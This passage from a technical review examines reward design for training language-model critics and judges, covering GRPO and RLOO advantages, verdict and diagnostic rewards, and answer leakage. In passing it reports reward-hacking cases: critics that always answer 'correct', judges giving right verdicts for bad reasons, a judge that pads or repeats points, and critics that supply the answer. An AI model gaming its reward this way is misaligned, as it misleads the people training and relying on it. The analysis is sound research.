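In their main experiments, though, Xi and colleagues used a different estimator, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). It compares each reward with the mean of the other rewards in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of a correct answer, and the answer is still correct after revision for three of them.

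| Reward | Four rewards | GRPO advantage, kept / spoiled | RLOO advantage, kept / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade of revision | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.33 / −1.00 |
| Change in grade | 0, 0, 0, −1 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.33 / −1.00 |
| Repair-weighted | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.07 / −0.20 |

Under RLOO the first two rewards are still equivalent, which fits the finding that both made the critic conservative. The third reward cuts the weight of what the critic learns from right first answers to a fifth but leaves wrong first answers at full weight, so it should make the critic aggressive.

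The paper specifies only "policy gradient" for the preliminary experiment, the general family that includes both estimators, and it doesn't state whether the critiques in a group share a first answer. If they do, the contrast between conservative and aggressive critics depends on not dividing by the standard deviation, and it should disappear in a system like CTRL, which uses standardised GRPO. Trainers using such a system can't correct a conservative critic by giving repairs more weight.

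A verdict reward doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the critique itself. Two critiques of the same answer that reach opposite verdicts earn different verdict rewards, and the difference remains after both subtraction and division.

### Judging first, then advising

Xi and colleagues train their critic in two stages. It marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the final answer. In the first stage the generator revises nothing. The critic earns only the verdict reward, *V(c)*, which is 1 or 0, and a KL penalty keeps it close to its fine-tuned starting point. In the second stage the generator revises its answers, and training maximises

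$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y_1) + \beta_1 V(c)\big] - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\mathrm{I}}\,\|\,Q_\theta),$$

where *Q_I* is the critic at the end of the first stage. The verdict reward and the new KL penalty are both there to stop the critic from losing its judgment while it learns to give advice. How much the verdict counts is unclear, since the paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another.

The table shows results for critics and generators built on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct after revision, and AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

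| Critic | MATH: accuracy / verdicts | GSM8K: accuracy / verdicts | AQuA: accuracy / verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 / – | 75.7 / – | 63.4 / – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8 / 67.6 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 59.5 / 68.7 |
| CTRL's method | 53.9 / 71.4 | 81.4 / 83.4 | 65.0 / 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 / 85.2 | 87.7 / 90.4 | 65.8 / 78.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02 points is the average improvement over having no critic. Compared with CTRL's method, which rewards only the revision, the average gain on these three sets is 3.9 points. The reported gain of 5.70 points on SVAMP and TheoremQA, two problem sets the critic hadn't trained on, is also measured against having no critic, and the lead over CTRL's method there is about 2.5 points. The difference in verdicts is larger, at 9 points on average.

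Tests with a much stronger generator show the weakness of the other critics most clearly. Xi and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter critics assess answers by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was right 79.1 per cent of the time on MATH-500, a sample of MATH problems, and 21.4 per cent of the time on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. The critic trained with CTRL's method gave correct verdicts 79.4 and 21.1 per cent of the time, almost the same as a critic that called every answer correct. Critique-RL's critic scored 89.2 and 46.6 per cent, but despite these better verdicts, its advice raised the large generator's accuracy by only 1.2 and 2.1 points.

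Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn, using 3-billion-parameter models:

| Training | MATH: accuracy / verdicts | AQuA: accuracy / verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 / 82.8 | 56.7 / 69.9 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 / 79.7 | 53.9 / 66.5 |
| First stage only | 45.9 / 78.7 | 54.7 / 68.2 |
| No verdict reward or KL penalty in second stage | 47.3 / 77.7 | 53.5 / 61.6 |
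| Change in grade as second-stage reward | 48.2 / 82.6 | 53.9 / 68.4 |
| Repair-weighted second-stage reward | 47.7 / 82.0 | 54.7 / 68.4 |

Having a verdict reward matters more than the order of the stages. Verdict accuracy on MATH was 66.5 per cent after fine-tuning alone, 79.7 after training with both rewards from the start, and 82.8 with the full method. Without the verdict reward and the KL penalty, the second stage lowered verdict accuracy on AQuA from 68.2 to 61.6 per cent, slightly below its level after fine-tuning.

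The smaller differences are harder to interpret. The critic trained only on the first stage had half as many training steps as the full method. If the critiques in a group shared a first answer, rewarding the revision's grade would be equivalent under RLOO to rewarding the change in grade, and the 2.8-point gap between them on AQuA, or seven of the 254 test questions, would be due to chance.

Running the two stages a second time brought further gains on MATH:

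| Point in training | Accuracy after revision | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | – |
| After fine-tuning | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| Round 1, first stage | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Round 1, second stage | 48.6 | 82.8 |
| Round 2, first stage | 49.5 | 85.0 |
| Round 2, second stage | 51.0 | 86.5 |

In the first stage, learning to judge raised verdict accuracy by 12.2 points but accuracy after revision by only 1.7. The second stage added 4.1 points to verdict accuracy and 2.7 to accuracy after revision. Verdicts can evidently improve under a diagnostic reward when a verdict reward accompanies it. Judging and advising also seem to support each other. In another test, Xi and colleagues told the critics which answers were wrong, so that only the quality of their advice mattered, and the Critique-RL critic still outperformed the others.

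### Three other ways to combine the rewards

RefCritic, the mathematics critic of Tang and colleagues, makes the diagnostic reward conditional on the verdict. A correct verdict always earns 1. If the first answer was wrong and the critic judged it wrong, the critique also earns λ times the share of eight revisions that were right. Critiques of right answers earn nothing for revision, so a critic gets no reward for a false alarm that leaves the generator's answer unchanged. In testing, the generator revises an answer only when the critic judges it wrong, so a right answer is kept if the verdict is "right".

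In this team's earlier comparison, rewarding successful revisions during the last 300 training steps improved accuracy more than continuing to reward verdicts alone. When the team instead used both rewards from the start, with no verdict-only stage, accuracy after revision on AIME 2025 was 19.5 per cent, 1.7 points below the staged version. Some of that gap may come from the staged version's longer training, since verdict training alone, when continued for the same 900 steps, did about as well as using both rewards from the start.

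The results were weaker for a second critic, built on a model that DeepSeek had already trained for long reasoning. Adding the diagnostic reward raised the generator's accuracy from 55.1 to 56.3 per cent on AIME 2025, but lowered it from 73.5 to 72.8 on AIME 2024 and from 80.4 to 80.3 on a set of olympiad problems. The verdict reward had produced almost all of that critic's improvement over fine-tuning.

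Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, add the two rewards together. Their system, WebLoop, trains one model to write web pages, criticise them and revise them. The critic sees the source code and a list of requirements, and it predicts which requirements the page satisfies. Automated tests in a browser provide the true results. The verdict reward is

$$D = a_{\mathrm{fail}} + a_{\mathrm{pass}} - 1,$$

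where *a_fail* is the share of failed requirements that the critic identifies and *a_pass* the share of satisfied ones. If a page has both kinds, a critic that calls every requirement satisfied earns 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that calls every requirement failed. Critique-RL's simpler verdict reward lacks this safeguard. If three quarters of first answers are right, a critic can earn 0.75 on average by always saying "correct".

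WebLoop's diagnostic reward, *H*, is the average score of three revised pages minus the score of the draft. For the first 15 updates the critic's reward is the verdict reward, *D*, alone, and after that it is *H* + 0.2*D*. All the critiques in a group concern the same draft and the advantages are standardised, so subtracting the draft's score doesn't change them. The weight of 0.2 may be misleading, because under GRPO the influence of each term depends on how much it varies within a group. If *H* typically varied by 0.05 between critiques and *D* by 0.3, then 0.2*D* would vary by 0.06, and the verdict would have slightly more influence than the improvement.

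Meng and colleagues compared four versions of the critic's reward on a 9-billion-parameter model. The table gives scores before and after revision on WebRise and WebGen-Bench, two sets of web-page tasks with automated tests.

| Critic's reward | WebRise: first page / revised | WebGen-Bench: first page / revised |
|---|---|---|
| *D* only | 36.9 / 40.5 | 26.6 / 33.2 |
| *H* only | 34.3 / 38.0 | 22.7 / 34.6 |
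| Both from the start | 37.3 / 39.5 | 29.1 / 33.2 |
| *D*, then both | 39.1 / 41.5 | 34.2 / 38.9 |

The staged reward produced the best final pages, which Meng and colleagues take as support for teaching diagnosis first. But its lead came from better first pages. Revision improved the page most with the diagnostic reward alone, by 3.7 points on WebRise and 11.9 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 2.4 and 4.7 for the staged reward. This doesn't prove that the critic trained on *H* alone was better, because a weaker first page leaves more to repair. Generator and critic share all their weights in WebLoop, so learning to diagnose faults may have helped the model avoid them.

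The same paper offers some evidence against relying on Critique-RL's method outside mathematics. When Meng and colleagues adapted it to web pages with a fixed generator, revised pages scored 33.8 on WebRise and 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 32.8 and 31.1 when the untrained model criticised and revised its own pages.

*ReCrit* has no separate verdict reward and weights the four possible transitions differently: 1.0 for a repair, 0.6 for a right answer that stays right, −0.1 for a wrong answer that stays wrong, and −1.0 for a spoiled answer. It trains the model that answers, which receives ready-made feedback that challenges its answer, asks it to check, or agrees with it, and must then keep or change its answer. As derived above, these weights would cancel out under standardised GRPO if every attempt in a group began with the same first answer, but *ReCrit* samples several first answers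 to each question. In a group with one transition of each kind, the advantages are about +1.15 for the repair, +0.63 for the preserved answer, −0.30 for the answer that stays wrong, and −1.48 for the spoiled one. A reward for the final grade would give the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

Mixing first answers within a group can make the update discourage correct behaviour. If three attempts in a group of four repair a wrong answer and the fourth correctly keeps a right one, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 because it happened to start from a better answer.

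The weighting still helped in *ReCrit*'s experiments. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the final grade alone repaired 3.9 per cent of answers in response to feedback and spoiled 3.7 per cent, nearly cancelling out the gain. Rewarding transitions raised repairs to 7.5 per cent and lowered spoiled answers to 3.3 per cent, and adjusting the weights lowered spoiled answers to 2.2 per cent. A small penalty of 0.1 for staying wrong led to more repairs than no penalty, but a penalty of 0.4 led to fewer repairs and more spoiled answers.

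### Where the labels come from

A verdict reward needs a label for the first answer. In mathematics and programming, the grader that checks the revised answer can also provide this label, and grading takes much less compute than generating revisions. Researchers turned to diagnostic rewards partly to avoid labelling, but in these fields that is a weak reason to leave out a verdict reward.

The objection is stronger for open-ended tasks. In RCO, for example, the fixed judge chooses between two answers, which doesn't determine whether the first one was good. Xi and colleagues tried one way to address this for summaries of news articles. A learned reward model scored each summary, and the critic predicted the score. The critic's verdict reward fell steadily from 1 to 0 as its prediction error grew. The average error dropped from 2.77 to 0.98 points on the critic's ten-point scale, and revised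 summaries scored 20.81, compared with 19.94 for an untrained critic and 19.69 without revision. But the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the critic may have learned what that model scores highly rather than what makes a good summary.

Even automated tests give imperfect labels. Meng and colleagues compared their browser tests with the judgments of two reviewers on 300 interactions with web pages. The tests agreed with one reviewer 88 per cent of the time and with the other 90 per cent, while the reviewers agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time.

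### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A critic can also earn a full verdict reward for a critique with a useless reason, such as "Incorrect. The function should use a while loop" for the faulty program in the introduction. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, state the problem formally. Let a judge write a reason *r* and a verdict *v* about an input *x*, and let *v\** be the correct verdict. The expected verdict reward is

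$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(v = v^*)\big] = \pi_\theta(v^*|x) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r, v^*|x).$$

The reward depends only on the total probability that the judge reaches the correct verdict, however that probability is split between good and bad reasons.

Tang and colleagues observed the problem in critics they had fine-tuned on critiques with correct verdicts. On a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to AIME 2025 problems, fine-tuning raised verdict accuracy from 51.8 to 80.6 per cent, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5 to 15.0 per cent. The critics often reached the right verdict through faulty or superficial reasoning, and their suggestions were vague. The verdict accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks, because only 14.4 per cent of first answers were right. If the test kept that proportion, a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored about 86 per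 cent.

Training on verdicts can even make the reasons worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, studied judges that compare two answers by listing criteria, choosing a winner on each criterion, and then choosing an overall winner. They trained a judge with GRPO, rewarding correct overall choices. Accuracy on the overall choice rose from 72.75 to 74.93 per cent, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.62 to 54.28 per cent. The judge's criteria also matched those in human feedback less closely. The researchers conclude that the judge had learned to pick a winner first, perhaps from its length or style, and then fill in the criteria to fit. A language model converted the human feedback into reference judgments and did the scoring, so these figures depend partly on that model.

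To fix this, they also reward the intermediate judgments. They train a second model beforehand, freeze it, and give it the two answers and a single criterion, but not the other criteria or the judge's overall choice. They reward the judge for each criterion on which it agrees with this model. During training, the judge also receives guidance from reference lists of criteria. Accuracy on the criteria rose to 65.75 per cent, compared with 56.45 per cent without the reward for individual criteria. Accuracy on the overall choice also rose, to 76.68 per cent.

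Sun and colleagues instead collect several judgments of the same pair of answers, all with the correct verdict, and use DPO to favour the best-reasoned one over the worst. They score the reasoning on whether its claims are true and follow from one another, whether it covers the important differences, and whether those claims are enough to support the verdict. For the last test, they assume the worst about anything the judge leaves out. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.7 and readability 0.3. If the judge picks program A and establishes only that A is far more readable, the support is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, because A could still be the less correct program. If it had established only that A was far more correct, the support would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4.

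They compared this method with training on verdicts alone, using the same source data. The judge built on Qwen3-8B improved from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent on RM-Bench, a test of whether judges can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. On JudgeBench, where a judge had to choose correctly whichever answer came first, it improved from 48.3 to 52.0 per cent. A judge built on Llama 3.1 8B improved by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 on JudgeBench. Better reasons thus seem to lead to better verdicts, at least in models of this size. But both remedies depend on other language models to assess the reasons, and those models can also make mistakes.

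A diagnostic reward offers another check on a critic's reasons, because advice based on a wrong diagnosis is less likely to produce a successful repair. RefCritic's results are consistent with this. Tang and colleagues gave it no labels for individual steps, only the verdict and revision rewards, and tested it on ProcessBench, where a critic must find the first faulty step in a mathematical solution. It scored 68.0 on average, compared with 49.7 for the untrained model, but they didn't report how much of the gain came from each reward. Xi and colleagues checked the reasons more directly by asking GPT-4o to assess 600 critiques that had led to successful repairs, with the correct solutions at hand. GPT-4o judged the verdict correct in 96.2 per cent of cases and rated 93.3 per cent of the critiques as high quality. The sample contained only successful repairs, so it excluded critiques of answers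 that were already right, where neither reward tests the critic's reasons.

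## Whether the critique caused the improvement

A critique can earn a diagnostic reward without having caused the improvement. With the faulty list function from the introduction, almost any critique will lead to working code if the generator would notice the problem with negative numbers on a second reading. A weaker generator might break the loop while trying to apply an exact diagnosis, so a good critique would earn nothing. The critic could also write out the corrected function for the generator to copy, and receive the full reward without diagnosing anything.

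In the notation used for CTRL, *s(c)* is the expected grade of a revision made after the critique *c*. We can write *s(∅)* for the expected grade when the same generator revises the same answer without a critique. The critique contributes *s(c)* − *s(∅)*, which can be negative.

### How much depends on the generator

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) replaced either the critic or the reviser with a larger model and kept everything else the same. They tested each combination on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a set of writing assignments with an automatic grader. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B rated each critique without seeing the revision, and separately rated how closely the revision followed the critique. All scores are on a ten-point scale.

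| Change | Quality of the critique | How closely the revision follows it | Gain in the answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (five comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser (four comparisons) | same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

A larger critic led to slightly better revisions in all five comparisons, but a larger reviser helped about four times as much on average. Some of the larger reviser's benefit may have nothing to do with the critiques, since a larger model probably also rewrites better on its own, and this experiment had no revisions made without critiques for comparison.

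One example shows how a higher-rated critique can be less useful. For a story about martial arts, gpt-oss-120B gave the 32-billion-parameter critic's critique 9.00 and the 8-billion-parameter critic's 8.33. The smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the generator made most of them. The larger critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together, and the generator carried out only parts of this. The revision scored 8.75 for how well it followed the smaller critic's advice and 3.50 for how well it followed the larger critic's. Kim and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

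Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found the same imbalance with untrained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On the four tasks with percentage scores (planning meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles and speeding up programs), changing the critic's size moved the score by 4 to 9 points, while changing the reviser's size moved it by 13 to 50. They also tested a fifth task, filling a gap in a story. Across all five tasks, revision made the answers worse on average in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser.

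They then read 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse. In 41 of these, it had changed parts of the answer that were already correct, even though the critique wasn't misleading. The largest model, given the same critique, generally left those parts alone. A diagnostic reward would have penalized the critic for all 41 critiques.

Whether a critique changes the answer also depends on the procedure around the models. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two protocols for passing a reviewer's comments to a model solving mathematical problems. It reports that useful criticism changed the next answer 33.6 per cent of the time under one and 93.5 per cent under the other. Part of the difference comes from the rules for submitting answers. In one case the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the system submitted the old one.

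### What a second attempt achieves without a critique

Kim and colleagues also ran the missing comparison. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same first answers using four kinds of feedback. The first answers scored 72.33 out of 100 on average. Matched critiques were written about the answer being revised, by a critic trained with Kim and colleagues' own reward, described below. "Shuffled" critiques came from the same critic but were written about a different answer. The generic critique was a fixed text asking for better clarity, relevance and so on.

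| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain over first answer | Gain over uncritiqued revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 | – |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 | +0.04 |
| Shuffled critique | 72.88 | +0.55 | −0.42 |
| Matched critique | 75.11 | +2.78 | +1.81 |

About a third of the improvement after a matched critique would have happened without any critique. The remaining 1.8 points seem to come from what the critique said about that particular answer. Using shuffled critiques as the baseline would raise the figure to 2.2 points, but that would include the harm done by irrelevant advice.

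The correction increases the trained critic's relative advantage. With the untrained gpt-oss-120B as the critic, revision gained 1.49 points. The trained critic's raw gain was nearly twice as large, and its gain was three and a half times as large once 0.97 is subtracted from both. But the table has no row for an untrained Qwen3-8B critic, so it doesn't show how much the training added.

The share of the improvement that needs no critic can be larger. Yu and colleagues used a utility scale on which 50 means that revision neither helps nor harms on balance. Revisions made without a critique scored 72.6, and those made with their critic, built on Llama 3 8B, scored 84.3, so about two thirds of the gain above 50 required no critic.

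Yang and colleagues found larger effects. Revisions guided by critiques from their smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, scored 3.7 to 11.1 points higher on average than revisions made without critiques, depending on the task. They conclude that extra computation alone can't explain the benefit. Their baseline doesn't quite establish this, because writing a critique takes an additional model call that the baseline lacks. Generic or shuffled critiques would have been a stricter control.

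Such controls also need a test on which the model has room to improve. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) compares three models whose training data differed only in the critiques. One was trained with relevant critiques, one with critiques taken from unrelated problems, and one with a fixed sentence in place of the critiques. The models scored 85.5, 85.6 and 85.7 per cent on GSM8K, but the base model already scored 85.3 per cent, so the result is little evidence about whether relevance matters.

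### Subtracting the unaided attempt

These controls suggest an obvious correction to the diagnostic reward. The trainer has the generator revise each first answer *K* times without a critique, giving the answers *y₁^∅* to *y_K^∅*, and subtracts their average grade:

$$r(c) = R(y_1) - b, \qquad b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(y_k^{\varnothing})$$

The expected value of this reward is *s(c)* − *s(∅)*. For matched critiques in the experiment above, it would be 1.81 points instead of 2.78.

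As a training signal, though, the subtraction usually changes nothing. The term *b* doesn't depend on which critique the critic wrote, so its average effect on the gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log Q_\theta(c|z)\big] = b\,\nabla\sum_c Q_\theta(c|z) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

If all the critiques in a GRPO group concern the same first answer and share one value of *b*, then *b* cancels in every update, just as *R(y₀)* does.

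GRPO therefore already accounts, on average, for what the generator can do alone. Luck in a single revision remains a problem, and subtracting the same *b* from every reward does not reduce it.

The subtraction adds noise if the trainer draws a new uncritiqued revision for each critique. Chance variation in that revision's grade then enters the reward, roughly doubling the reward's variance if revisions succeed about half the time with or without a critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) makes a similar argument about training a generator on its revisions. Subtracting each first attempt's own grade doesn't bias the gradient, but it adds the full variance of that grade, whereas subtracting the average of *N* first attempts adds only one *N*th of it.

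When a group mixes critiques of different first answers, the subtraction does change individual updates. Without it, a worthless critique of an easily improved answer can outscore a good critique of one that is hard to improve. These errors average out over many groups unless the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation. With that division, the subtraction affects how heavily each critique counts.

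In other cases, the unaided score changes the average direction of training only if it is used in some way other than plain subtraction. One option is to use it as a threshold. The 2024 method described earlier kept a critique for imitation if more than three of ten revisions were correct. If the generator repairs a solution 40 per cent of the time unaided, this rule would keep a useless critique 62 per cent of the time. Requiring the success rate to exceed the unaided rate by some margin would remove many of these useless critiques. Another option is to set negative differences to zero, but then a harmful critique gets the same reward as a useless one.

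Some researchers bend the reward instead. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gives more credit for improving an answer that is already good. If the first answer scores *s₀* and the revision *s₁*, its reward works out as

$$g = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta},$$

where η is a small positive constant. With η = 0.01, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.61, and one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.06. The part that depends on *s₀* still cancels within a group, but the curve changes the relative rewards of the revisions. With pass-or-fail grades, even the curve has no effect under standardised GRPO, because there are only two possible values.

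If the critic and generator share weights, the model could also increase *s(c)* − *s(∅)* by getting worse at revising without a critique. The trainer can avoid this by treating *b* as a constant and never updating the model on the uncritiqued revisions.

### Rewarding critiques that the generator follows

Kim and colleagues approach the credit problem by having a grader read the whole exchange. Their reward is called TAISCORE, for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. The grader, gpt-oss-120B, receives the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision, and gives four scores from 1 to 10:

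- whether the critique is faithful to the answer, specific, important and actionable
- whether the revision follows the critique
- whether the revision improves the point that the critique raised
- whether the critique and the revision stay true to the original task

The grader then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. It writes the four other scores first so that they can inform the final one, but no formula combines them. It is instructed to give a low score if the answer improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. Training uses GRPO, with four critiques of each first answer and one revision per critique.

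TAISCORE doesn't measure *s(∅)*. If a critique suggests a stronger ending and the generator would have strengthened the ending anyway, the critique can still get full marks. TAISCORE is probably less noisy than rewarding the outcome alone, because a lucky improvement elsewhere in the text doesn't raise the critique's score.

To test the reward, Kim and colleagues trained three critics from Qwen3-8B, each with a different reward. The "outcome-gain" reward depends only on whether the revision is better than the first answer, and the "critique-quality" reward is based on a rating of the critique that ignores the revision. They then used each critic to produce 6,000 pairs of first and revised answers, and trained the generator with DPO to prefer the revised ones. The table shows the generator's scores after this training on WritingBench, on the creative part of HelloBench, another writing test,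 and on DeepResearch-Gym, which scores a research report by the share of reference points it covers.

| Source of the critiques | WritingBench | HelloBench, creative | DeepResearch-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46 |
| Critique-quality reward | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19 |
| Outcome-gain reward | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37 |
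| TAISCORE | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21 |

TAISCORE's lead over the outcome-gain reward on WritingBench is only 0.33 points. The standard deviations are about 0.1, but they come from three sets of outputs by the same trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The lead was twice as large, 0.67 points, when the researchers scored the critics' revisions directly. It may have narrowed because only revisions that a grader preferred to the first answer went into the DPO pairs. On creative HelloBench tasks the lead is 8.6 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

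Human readers also preferred the TAISCORE-trained generator. Three students compared answers to 50 WritingBench tasks, and the majority preferred its answer to the original generator's in 42 cases and the original's in 3. It beat the generator trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques by 35 to 7. The students didn't compare TAISCORE with the outcome-gain reward, so the evidence for that comparison comes only from automatic graders.

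The reward depends heavily on its grader, gpt-oss-120B. To check that grader, Kim and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 exchanges, four for each of 200 tasks. The two models agreed on the best critique for 89.5 per cent of tasks, but when critiques tied for first place, any overlap counted as agreement. On pairs of critiques that neither model scored as tied, they agreed on the better one 77.9 per cent of the time. The exchanges came from an untrained critic, so this comparison can't show whether a critic trained against gpt-oss-120B learns to exploit that grader's preferences.

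Judges can exploit rewards for the text of a critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes judges rewarded for covering the points in human critiques. One learned to list too many points, which raised its reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. Under a measure that also penalised irrelevant points, a judge in a long training run began to repeat identical points.

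### When the critic supplies the answer

Comparing against a revision made without a critique doesn't detect a critic that supplies the answer, because its critique does cause the improvement. Someone who only wants a working program may not mind, but such a critic no longer needs to find the fault, and it can't help with problems it can't solve. A generator trained on the revisions also learns from answers it only copied.

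In some systems, the critique's contribution can't be separated from the reviser's. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to score an answer, explain the score, suggest a change and write the revised answer. The model improved 73.17 per cent of answers, as scored by GPT-5. Since the same model writes both the suggestion and the revision, this figure doesn't show whether the suggestion was useful.

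No published study seems to have counted how often critics trained with a diagnostic reward reveal the answer. Kim and colleagues tell their critic not to rewrite the response, but TAISCORE has no separate check for rewrites, so a critique containing one could well score highly for being specific, actionable and closely followed.

The closest measurement, in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), is of the effect on the generator. A 4-billion-parameter teacher model lists the errors in a smaller student model's mathematical solution. The student sees this critique and the correct answer, rewrites the solution from the last error onwards, and then learns to produce the rewrite without seeing either. Its average accuracy on six sets of problems was 54.65 per cent, compared with 50.08 per cent after ordinary training by the same teacher.

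Leaving the correct answer out of the feedback lowered the score by 0.85 points, not much more than the variation between training runs. Leaving out the critique but keeping the answer lowered it by 5.90 points, so the student did worse than with ordinary training. The researchers think the student learned to state answers without the reasoning that leads to them. Replacing both with generic feedback lowered the score by only 1.46 points, a drop of about a third of the method's gain. The teacher's diagnosis may still have helped there, because it determined where the rewrite began.

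Showing a model the correct solution is also a poor substitute for showing it a critique, judging by its next-word predictions. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B reread its own faulty solutions to logic puzzles. When the model was given a critique, its most likely next word was a sign of self-correction, such as "Wait", 23.9 per cent of the time after an error and 7.7 per cent of the time after a sound passage. When it was given the reference solution instead, both figures were 4.9 per cent. In their main measurements, they also used critiques of other problems as a placebo to test whether the content of the critique mattered.

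Researchers who train tutors have addressed answer leakage more directly, because a tutor that gives away the answer has failed at its job. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewards a tutor for how often a student model solves the problem after their conversation, and subtracts a penalty if any of several judges rejects the teaching. *PEARL* (2026) uses a reward model that scores answer leakage among other qualities. Under such schemes, a tutor can still earn a higher reward by leaking the answer if the gain in solved problems outweighs the penalty. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) therefore makes it a strict condition that the tutor neither states the solution nor leaves only trivial work for the student.

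A similar condition could apply to critics, although it would depend on a language model to detect leaks. It would also need a different definition of a leak, because a good critique can leave almost nothing to do. For the list function, "start from the first element instead" does this, and it is exactly what a good critic should write.

If the critic has privileged information, trainers can limit what it passes on. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares an answer with a list of marking criteria and selects up to three types of improvement from a fixed list of eight. It then writes its advice in a separate call, without seeing the criteria. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to help a judge reconsider a wrong choice between two answers. It withholds the correct choice and doesn't tell the judge that it was wrong,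 since the judge could otherwise just switch to the other answer. Neither measure would stop a critic that can solve the problem itself from giving away the answer.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to measure dependence on help without asking a judge. Let *P_h(τ)* be the probability that a model writes the solution τ with a hint, and *P(τ)* the probability without it. "Hint reliance", ρ, is the average of log(*P_h(τ)*/*P(τ)*) over correct solutions written with the hint. If the model succeeds with probability *p_h* with the hint and *p* without it, then

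$$p \ge p_h\,e^{-\rho}.$$

A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a hint and has a reliance of 0.5 must succeed at least 49 per cent of the time without it. If the reliance is 3, that minimum falls to 4 per cent. Trainers could calculate the same quantity for critiques and revisions. But a high reliance doesn't prove that the critic gave away the answer, because an accurate diagnosis can also lead the generator to a solution it would rarely have found alone.

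### Accurate judges and useful judges

The WritingBench comparisons suggest that readers often can't recognise a useful critique by its quality, which is why much of this measurement is necessary. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between the accuracy and usefulness of judges that score answers to medical and scientific questions. They measured a judge's accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, and its usefulness by training small generators on its scores.

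Asking gpt-oss-20B for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of "true" or "false" made it less accurate in all four settings. But generators trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, though most differences were small. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, so more groups of answers give GRPO a training signal. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation was often best for both training and accuracy, producing the best generators in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight.

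In a separate experiment, answers improved in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, after one revision using advice from either gpt-oss-20B or another judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Zhang and colleagues compared these revisions only with the first answers, so an unknown part of the gain would have happened without the advice. Comparisons between judges avoid this problem because the generator's unaided improvement is the same for both. Advice from Qwen3-30B-A3B led to larger gains than advice from gpt-oss-20B in every matched comparison, which is better evidence that the content of the advice mattered.

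### Critics matched to one generator

A critic's usefulness may also depend on which generator it was trained with. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from Qwen3-8B with the same reward and budget, but used a different generator to revise the answers for each. They then used each critic to produce training pairs for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 74.62 with the critic trained on Llama-3.2-3B's revisions, to 75.08 with the critic trained on Qwen3-4B's, and to 75.96 with the critic trained on Qwen3-8B's.

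Both mismatched critics were less useful than the untrained gpt-oss-120B, whose critiques had brought the generator to 75.41. The small critic's lead over this much larger model therefore seems to depend on having trained with the generator it later advised. The experiment is small, and the worst-matched generator was both the smallest and the only one outside the Qwen3 family, so it isn't clear whether ability or family made the difference. A generator that keeps learning also becomes less like the one its critic trained with, so Kim and colleagues retrain the critic as the generator changes.

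## The case for training generator and judge together

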